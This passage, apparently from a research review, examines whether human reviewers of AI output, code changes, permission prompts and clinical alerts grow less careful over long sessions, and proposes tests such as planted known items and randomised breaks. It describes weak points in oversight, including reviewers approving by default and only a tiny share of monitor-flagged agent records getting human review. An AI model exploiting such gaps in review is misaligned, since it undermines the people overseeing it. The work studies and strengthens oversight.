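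Abdulmumin and colleagues found that agreement depended most on how close together in time the three students labelled a tweet. Kappa was 0.98 when all three labelled it within a minute of each other and 0.65 when their labels were more than a day apart. The gap can't change a label by itself, but it partly measures how far the project had gone, because the students labelled the early batches close together and the late ones far apart. The students were told to work independently, but near-perfect agreement on an ambiguous distinction would also arise if they had been sitting together and talking.

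The order of items can affect labels even when annotators aren't tired. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), an annotator reports giving a text a lower subjectivity score after seeing several highly subjective ones. The paper also cites earlier work on such order effects, including a 2024 study by Jacob Beck and colleagues on hate speech. The same contrast effect might occur between parole cases. Because each Estonian annotator saw the texts in a different random order, the effect would make their scores disagree more.

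### Twice as much code to review

A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which a colleague usually reviews before it is merged. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told staff to double their output with AI tools. By April 2026, active developers were writing 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, based on the 564 with at least three active months.

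| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer each month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Pull requests with at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a human review that includes a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| Median length of a pull request | 35 lines | 61 lines |

Total volume rose to 3.1 times its earlier level and the number of reviewers to 1.5 times, so the average load per reviewer roughly doubled. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved about twice as many as before without comment.

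That pattern looks more like limited time than fatigue. If reviewers have time for only a fixed number of careful reviews, the careful share must fall when the volume rises, even if the last review of the day is as good as the first. Fatigue could still contribute, because people with twice the load may be more tired. He and colleagues had the time of every review, so they could have checked whether a reviewer's tenth review of the day draws fewer comments than the first, but they did not report such a comparison.

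#### What flat merge and revert rates can show

He and colleagues found that the merge rate, the share of pull requests that became part of the code, stayed essentially flat. The revert rate, the share that undo an earlier change, fell slightly. Neither rate measures how well people review.

A merge rate is an acceptance rate, so it could stay the same if AI tools produced worse code while reviewers became more lenient. "Flat" is also a loose description, because the researchers report in a footnote that the rate drifted from 91% to 85%, so the unmerged share rose from 9% to 15%. One would not expect that rise if reviewers were approving everything, although some code authors may have abandoned their own changes.

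Reverts say more, because they happen after a defect has got through. But three things have to happen first:

revert rate = q × (1 − h) × v

Here q is the share of proposed changes with a serious defect, h is the share of those defects that review catches, and v is the share of the remaining ones that somebody notices and undoes. The figures below are invented, and every row produces the same revert rate:

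| | q | h | v | Defective changes that get through | Revert rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful review | 10% | 60% | 25% | 4% | 1% |
| Weaker review, better code | 5% | 20% | 25% | 4% | 1% |
| Weaker review, fewer defects noticed | 10% | 20% | 12.5% | 8% | 1% |

In the last two rows, the share of defects that review catches falls to a third of what it was. In the last row, twice as many defective changes get through, but people also find fewer of them afterwards, which could easily happen if nobody has read the code. Automated reviewers may also catch defects that people now miss, so the combined h could hold steady while human review gets much worse.

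If h fell from 60% to 20% and nothing else changed, the revert rate would double, so a flat revert rate is evidence against a large fall in h that nothing else offset. He and colleagues interpret their results only as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, and acknowledge that both measures miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain.

#### Is AI-written code reviewed less carefully?

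Reviewers at this company did scrutinise AI-written changes. Adjusting for size, pull requests labelled as AI-written drew about 9% more human comments after the mandate, and took about 20% longer from first review to merging, than other pull requests by the same author in the same month.

Studies of public projects disagree about how much people review code that AI helped write. According to *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), people merge agents' pull requests faster on average than human ones, but comment more on those from four of the five agents studied. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that 79.0% of merged pull requests written by a person together with an AI had no outside review or comment. The studies cover different projects, and a small project may have nobody else to review a person's change.

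*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) suggests that some projects skip reviews deliberately. In the median project, almost every merged change had been reviewed. Among projects that merged some agents' changes without review, the share merged this way was 69% for tests, 41% for reorganised code and 25% for bug fixes. For human changes it was between 8% and 14%. The paper attributes the pattern to projects deciding which changes are risky. This is plausible, but the pattern doesn't rule out fatigue, because a tired reviewer trying to save effort would also skip the least important changes first.

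*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations and reports that human comments per thousand lines of code fell for both AI-written and other pull requests, which it calls suggestive of reduced attention. But the rate could also fall because changes got longer, since reviewers don't necessarily comment more on a longer change. If the number of comments on each change stayed the same, the growth from 35 to 61 lines per change at He and colleagues' company would reduce comments per line by 43%.

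### Warnings that clinicians override

In hospitals, people have been checking machines' suggestions for longer. Hospital software warns doctors that two drugs may interact, for instance, or reminds them that a patient is due for a vaccine. These systems mostly use fixed rules rather than modern AI, but the clinician still has to decide whether to act on each message.

Clinicians dismiss most drug-allergy alerts. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking*, a review, cites a study of two academic medical centres in which the override rate for these alerts rose from 83.3% in 2004 to 87.6% in 2013. The review defines alert fatigue as declining responsiveness to a type of alert after repeated exposure. A person can become less responsive in this way without being tired, and a night's sleep would not necessarily help.

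Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tested whether alert fatigue could come from having too much to process at once or from gradually getting used to an alert. They analysed about 1.27 million reminders and 326,000 drug alerts sent to 112 clinicians in and around New York.

Getting used to alerts did not seem to make clinicians accept fewer of them. Acceptance of six newly introduced reminders did not fall over the months after an initial peak. Acceptance was also unrelated to how many patients or visits a clinician had in a year. It was about 30% lower among clinicians for each additional reminder they received per visit, and about 10% lower for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient that year.

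Even without overload, limited time in a visit would produce a fall close to the 30% figure. If a doctor can act on only one reminder per visit, she accepts half of them when there are two, a third when there are three, and a quarter when there are four. Her acceptance rate falls by 33% from two reminders to three and by 25% from three to four. The median clinician was within this range, at 3.2 reminders per visit.

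Ignoring repeated reminders may be sensible, since a doctor who had a good reason to dismiss one in March may still have that reason in May. Ancker and colleagues measured whether clinicians accepted a message, but didn't assess whether accepting it was the right choice. They also measured workload by the year and compared clinicians' averages, so their results can't show how acceptance changes during a day.

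*Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a review, describes a study in which British nurses who received more than 20 alerts a shift overrode more of them than nurses who received fewer than 10, and more often reported that their vigilance had dropped. The reports are good evidence of how the nurses felt, but the study is weak evidence of worse decisions, because a ward that produces more alerts may also produce more useless ones.

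### Four other causes of weak review

Fatigue should make a person worse at the same work as they do more of it, and rest should reverse the decline. Weak review has at least four other causes, and each should produce a different pattern.

| Cause | Can it produce a decline over a session? | Result that would distinguish it from fatigue |
|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | Not by itself | Rested people miss more errors on the very first item if a machine has suggested the answer |
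| Rare errors | Yes, as people learn how rare they are | Rested people miss more when errors are rarer, and tired people catch more again when errors become common |
| Too little time per item | Yes, if people speed up | People do as well late as early if they spend the same time on each item |
| Trust earned by a good record | Yes, as the record grows | People become careful again when a new system takes over, but not after a break |

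#### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it enough. In *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026), misleading advice lowered the share of correct answers from 51% to 34% in an art task for non-experts (d of about 0.39) and from 51% to 44% in a dermatology task for professionals (d of about 0.16). A single bad suggestion can therefore harm performance as much as half an hour of hard concentration, even without a long run of decisions.

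In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. The researchers had planted the errors and knew the right answers. Each person saw ten tables, and the researchers scored the last seven, four of which came with a wrong figure.

People with a favourable view of AI missed more of the errors, and sceptics were more accurate overall. The researchers had measured these attitudes a week earlier, so a long session can't have caused them. Half the participants had to supply the right figure whenever they rejected the AI's, and they rejected fewer. They missed more errors but also wrongly changed fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy was hardly lower. People can therefore drift toward the default within ten items if the alternative takes more work.

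Fatigue may also worsen automation bias by making people rely more on AI suggestions. If so, misleading suggestions would do more harm as the session went on, while the performance of people working without suggestions would decline less. A study that showed everyone the AI's answer could not detect this.

#### Rare errors

Reviewers who rarely see an error may stop expecting one. This may be why the mammogram readers became less ready to recall women, and the testers who had approved 50 harmless commands were in a similar position.

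Not reading prompts can even be reasonable. Suppose careful reading takes 10 seconds per prompt and catches half of all dangerous commands, each of which would take two hours to repair. Reading then saves an average of one hour per dangerous command, which is 360 times as long as reading one prompt takes, so it saves time overall only if more than one command in 360 is dangerous. A person who learns that the true rate is lower will read less, however fresh they are. Beck and colleagues' results can't show how much the rarity of errors matters, because more than half of the scored suggestions in their study were wrong.

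#### Too little time

Reviewers often check each item less thoroughly because they have more to review, as happened at the company He and colleagues studied. The effect of this workload can be mistaken for fatigue, since both grow with the number of items. One way to separate them is to give rested people the same few seconds per item that reviewers take at the end of a long session. If the rested people do equally badly, the shortage of time is enough to explain the errors, though tiredness could still be the reason the reviewers sped up.

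Speeding up is not always harmful. Beck and colleagues' participants spent an average of 71 seconds on each of the first three tables and 48 seconds on each of the others. They may have spent much of the early time learning the task. Total time had almost no correlation with accuracy, although participants who took longer were somewhat more accurate after the researchers adjusted for age, attitudes and other differences.

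The kind of error made a larger difference. People caught 82% of spelling mistakes and invented figures, but only 31% of errors they could spot only by understanding the reporting rules. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of reviewers had no clear effect. More time or rest may not help a reviewer who lacks the knowledge to recognise an error.

#### Trust earned by a good record

A reviewer who has seen an AI get 50 answers right has some reason to check the next one less carefully. If the reviewer treats every error rate as equally likely before seeing any answers, then after n correct answers they should put the chance of an error on the next one at 1/(n + 2). That is 20% after three correct answers and about 2% after 50.

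Beck and colleagues tested the early part of this process by making the first three suggestions either all right or all wrong. By the same rule, someone who recognised three wrong answers should expect an 80% chance that the next is wrong, against 20% for someone who had seen three right ones. Yet the two groups did about equally well on the remaining tables. This is evidence against the idea that trust forms within a few items, though people who hadn't noticed the early errors had no reason to become suspicious. The result doesn't show what happens after 50 or 500 suggestions.

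Earned trust, the rarity of errors or fatigue could each explain the decline in Anthropic's experiment. Adding a break halfway through would help distinguish these explanations more than a larger sample would. If people still blocked only 5% of dangerous commands after half an hour's rest, fatigue would be an unlikely cause.

### Which kinds of review resemble earlier work

Reviewing an agent's plan or a substantial code change is much like nurse triage. The cases vary, each takes minutes rather than seconds, and the reviewer has to work out what is going on. If the Swedish helpline is a fair guide, any drift over a working day should be small, with a d of at most about 0.10. But a nurse has to reach her own rating, whereas a reviewer is given a finished answer and can approve it with a click. Approval is an easier default than any the nurse has, so a tired reviewer might drift further than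 a tired nurse.

Approving permission prompts and dismissing repeated alerts are more like monitoring for rare faults, except that a prompt waits for an answer, as a mammogram does. If people who approve commands change as the mammogram readers did, flagging less but still telling dangerous commands from safe ones almost as well, they will miss more dangerous commands late in a session and also block fewer safe ones. But mammogram readers are trained to search, and searching is their whole job. A permission prompt interrupts a programmer's real work, so she may not be searching at all.

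The quality of people's choices may or may not decline over a long run of labelling and comparing texts, depending on the task. Someone who only has to say which of two answers she prefers is in much the same position as the people who chose between imaginary candidates. Finding out which answer is true is harder, so a decline is more likely.

*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) describes a system that divides cases between a person and an AI, taking into account how many the person has handled. The researchers simulated the person instead of observing one. They assumed that performance changes during a warm-up and then declines along an S-shaped curve as cases accumulate. The system may be useful where people follow such a curve, but if the curve is wrong, it could take cases away from a person who is still judging them well.

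## How much a decline would cost, and how to test for one

The harm from a decline in judgment depends on how much the decisions matter. People who work with AI systems often ask for several versions of something, such as a function or a plan, and keep the one that looks best. For that kind of choice, a simple model can estimate how much worse the chosen version will be if people become less able to tell good versions from bad.

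### Choosing the best of several proposals

Suppose the true quality of the proposals follows a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1, and a reviewer perceives each one with a random error whose standard deviation is σ. Her impressions then have a standard deviation of √(1 + σ²), so the best-looking of k proposals looks better than average by E[max of k] × √(1 + σ²). Here E[max of k] is the average size of the largest of k random draws from a standard normal curve. Part of that apparent lead is luck, and on average only 1/(1 + σ²) of it is real. Her gain over picking at random is therefore

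gain = E[max of k] / √(1 + σ²)

*Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) proves an equivalent result for a judge that scores several candidates and picks the highest-scoring one.

With five proposals, E[max of k] is 1.163. If σ rises from 1.0 to 1.2, the gain falls from 0.82 to 0.74 standard deviations, a loss of about 10%. These values of σ are illustrative, not measured from real reviewers.

A team could estimate σ by counting how often a reviewer picks the better of two proposals. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* also derives the conversion: accuracy = ½ + arcsin(ρ)/π, where ρ = 1/√(1 + σ²) is the correlation between her impressions and the proposals' true quality.

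| σ | Correct about which of two is better | Gain from choosing among five |
|---|---|---|
| 0.73 | 80% | 0.94 |
| 1.0 | 75% | 0.82 |
| 1.2 | 72% | 0.74 |
| 1.96 | 65% | 0.53 |

A drop of three percentage points in these comparisons is enough to lose a tenth of the gain. The reviewer could make up for it by asking the AI for more proposals, but at σ = 1.2 she would need seven to do as well as she did with five at σ = 1.0, and so would have 40% more to read.

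She can lose as much by defaulting. Suppose σ stays at 1.0, but in 10% of cases she takes the first-listed proposal without reading the proposals. If the listing order is random, those picks are no better than average, so her gain falls to 0.9 × 0.82 = 0.74. This habit is easier to detect than a rise in σ. A reviewer who always reads the proposals will choose the first of five 20% of the time, while one with this habit will choose it 28% of the time. A team could find that difference in its ordinary records, without knowing which proposals were best.

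The reviewer may not notice a rise in σ, because larger errors produce more extreme impressions. At σ = 1.0, the proposal she picks looks 1.64 standard deviations better than average to her. At σ = 1.2, her pick looks 1.82 standard deviations better, even though it is actually worse. Asking people how good their late choices were could therefore miss a decline.

Agreement with an expert across many tasks can also be misleading. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, studied an AI judge that scored answers to 5,000 prompts. Its scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference scores overall, but at only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Much of the overall agreement came from some prompts having better answers than others. When the judge chose among four answers, it captured only 21% of the gain that perfect choices would have brought. A team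 that checks human reviewers should likewise test whether the reviewers can rank proposals for the same task.

A normal curve also describes some choices badly. If one of five proposals has a serious hidden flaw and the others are equally good, only the chance of noticing the flaw matters. A reviewer who notices it 80% of the time, and otherwise picks at random, will choose the flawed proposal in 4% of cases. If she notices it 75% of the time, she will choose it in 5%. How much that increase of one percentage point matters depends on what the flaw does.

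### A test for a review team

A team can find out whether its own reviewers get worse over a session by combining five steps.

| Step | Rival explanation it removes |
|---|---|
| Put the items in random order | Later items are harder or of a different kind |
| Insert items with known answers throughout the session | Reviewers changed their criterion but kept their discrimination |
| Decide by lot when each reviewer takes a break | Time of day, practice, or growing trust in the AI |
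| Record the time spent on each item | A longer queue left less time per item |
| Fix the analysis in advance | Somebody tried several measures and reported the one that showed a slope |

Random order is sometimes impossible, as with the commands in a single programming task. The team can still place the known items at random. Each known item should come early for half the reviewers and late for the rest, so that its difficulty does not affect the comparison.

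The known items must include both sound and flawed work, because otherwise a reviewer who rejected everything would get a perfect score. *EduPanel* (2026) describes such a check, in which experts reviewed an AI's ratings of teaching videos. They disagreed with 44% of the errors the researchers had planted and 10% of the correct ratings, which gives a d′ of about 1.1. But they often recognised a bad rating without changing their own ratings. A team should therefore decide beforehand whether an error counts as caught when a reviewer doubts it or only when the reviewer rejects it.

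The team could randomly assign each reviewer to take a break after one hour or after two. Shortly before the two-hour mark, only the first group will have rested, but it will be the same time of day for both groups and they will have had similar experience of the AI. If the rested group does better, fatigue is the likely reason. If the groups do equally well, the break may have been too short to restore anyone.

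This would not separate decision fatigue from general mental fatigue, but a team that only wants reliable reviews does not need to.

#### How many known items the test needs

To compare accuracy in the two halves of a session, the number of known items needed in each half is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the accuracy in each half, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level and 0.84 to 80% power. Detecting a fall from 80% to 75% takes about 1,090 known items per half. That fall is equivalent to a d of 0.16. If reviewers change no more than the Swedish helpline nurses could have (a d of about 0.10), accuracy would fall by only three points, and the test would need about 2,800 items per half.

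The formula assumes that every answer is independent, but answers from the same person are related. Comparing each reviewer with herself removes differences in general skill, but not differences in how much people decline. Suppose the average decline is five points, with a standard deviation of five points between people. A team of 20 reviewers would then need about 1,800 known items per half, and a team of 40 would need about 1,350, so recruiting more reviewers reduces the total number of items needed.

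If 20 people each review 200 items a day, and one item in 20 has a known answer, the team reviews 100 known items in each half of the day, and the test takes 18 working days. If only half the known items are flawed, a test of flaw detection alone takes twice as long. Planting more flaws would shorten the test, but reviewers would then expect flaws more than they do in ordinary work.

It is easier to test whether reviewers choose the first-listed proposal more often later in the run. Detecting a rise from 20% to 28% takes about 440 ordinary choices in each half, and again more if reviewers differ from one another.

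At the companies that build the most capable AI systems, people may review too few items for such a test. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) report in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* that people at Anthropic review about 50 records of AI agents' activity a week, out of roughly 100,000 that automated monitors flag. At that rate, 2,180 known items would take up ten months of human review. The whole company reviews only about ten records per working day, so a long run of decisions is also unlikely to be why a reviewer misses something.

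### Do breaks, rotation and smaller batches help?

Breaks are the best-studied remedy. In *Give me a break!*, Albulescu, Macsinga and colleagues (2022) combined 22 samples totaling 2,335 people to estimate the effect of breaks of up to ten minutes. In the table, a positive d means the break helped.

| Outcome | Samples | d | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling more vigorous | 9 | 0.36 | 0.16 to 0.55 |
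| Feeling less fatigued | 9 | 0.35 | 0.19 to 0.50 |
| Performance, all tasks | 15 | 0.16 | −0.04 to 0.37 |
| Performance, after clerical tasks | 2 | 0.56 | 0.01 to 1.12 |
| Performance, after creative tasks | 3 | 0.38 | 0.11 to 0.64 |
| Performance, after cognitive tasks | 9 | −0.09 | −0.39 to 0.20 |

Short breaks made people feel better, but the evidence that breaks improved their work is weak. Even the improvement in how they felt may come partly from expectations, since people know whether they have had a break.

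Reviewing AI outputs is most like the cognitive tasks, where breaks had no measurable effect on performance. However, at least three of the nine cognitive-task experiments used breaks of about ten seconds, so they are weak evidence about a ten-minute rest. In 12 of the 22 samples, the control group also had some kind of break. Longer breaks were associated with better performance, by about 0.07 standard deviations per extra minute, but that figure comes from comparing experiments that also differed in other ways. Albulescu and colleagues suggest that recovering from very demanding tasks may take more than ten minutes.

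Other reviews do little to settle how breaks affect performance. *Individual Determinants of Rest-Break Behavior in Occupational Settings* cites studies of surgeons, students and driving examiners which found that breaks reduced fatigue or distress, but these findings again concern how people felt. *Rostering in Air Traffic Control* finds contradictory evidence on how long people can work without a break, possibly because the jobs differ. *Methods in Experimental Work Break Research* covers 93 studies from 1989 to 2019 and reports that most were exploratory and that researchers rarely checked whether their measures were valid.

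In the model of choosing among five proposals, if σ rises steadily from 1.0 to 1.2 over two hours, the reviewer loses about 5% of her gain on average. A break halfway through that restored her completely would recover about half of that loss, which is worth roughly three minutes of her work. By this rough estimate, a ten-minute break would take more time than it saved if she would otherwise have spent those minutes reviewing. The answer would be different for a team with time to spare, or one whose main concern is a rare disaster.

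There is less evidence that rotating between tasks helps. Only one experiment in the meta-analysis used a purely work-related break, so Albulescu and colleagues could not compare switching to other work with stopping altogether. In the 2025 depletion experiment, people who moved from one demanding task to a different one still did worse than the control group, which gives some reason to doubt that rotation works. But both tasks required them to hold back a response, so switching to quite different work might help more.

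The mammogram data are evidence against smaller batches, because readers recalled more healthy women early in a session than later. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues calculate that, in a programme screening two million women a year, the difference between the recall rates at the start of a session and at the 200th case amounts to 28,400 unnecessary recalls. Smaller batches would keep readers closer to the higher rate. A team checking for dangerous commands might accept the extra false alarms, because a false alarm does much less harm than a miss.

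#### Test items as a remedy

Inserted test items can improve detection as well as measure it. Many airports use a system called threat image projection, which adds pictures of weapons or bombs to X-ray images of real luggage. According to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, this makes threats less rare for the screeners, gives them feedback and records how well they perform.

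*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea on 102 students who searched for the letter T among Ls. The T appeared in 10% of ordinary trials. Adding 50 trials with feedback to every 250 ordinary ones helped the students find more of the targets in the ordinary trials, and false alarms stayed rare. The average improvement was about 0.57 times the standard deviation of the individual changes. This figure is on a different scale from the d values for breaks because it compares people with themselves.

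The students also took about 8% longer to decide that no target was present, in addition to the time spent on the extra trials. In a further experiment with two kinds of target, the benefit for each kind depended on how often it had appeared in the inserted trials. A team that plants only spelling mistakes may therefore get better at finding spelling mistakes but little better at finding other kinds.

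### What is cheap enough to adopt now

Listing proposals in random order takes almost no effort once the software does it, and it makes careless choices visible in the records. But if the AI's own ranking is better than chance, a reviewer who takes the first proposal without looking will do worse with a random list. A team could limit this harm by shuffling only some of the lists.

Known items are also worth adding now. If one item in 50 is a known item, they take about 2% of review time, plus the work of preparing them and making sure their answers are right. The best ones are probably real errors that the team found too late, since reviewers are less likely to recognise them as a test.

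Letting people take short breaks when they want them is reasonable because they feel better afterwards, even if their accuracy stays the same. Ten minutes in every two hours is about 8% of working time. It makes sense to wait for results from the team's own test before introducing compulsory rotation or small batches. With rotation, people have to learn a second job and lose time switching, and small batches may produce more false alarms.
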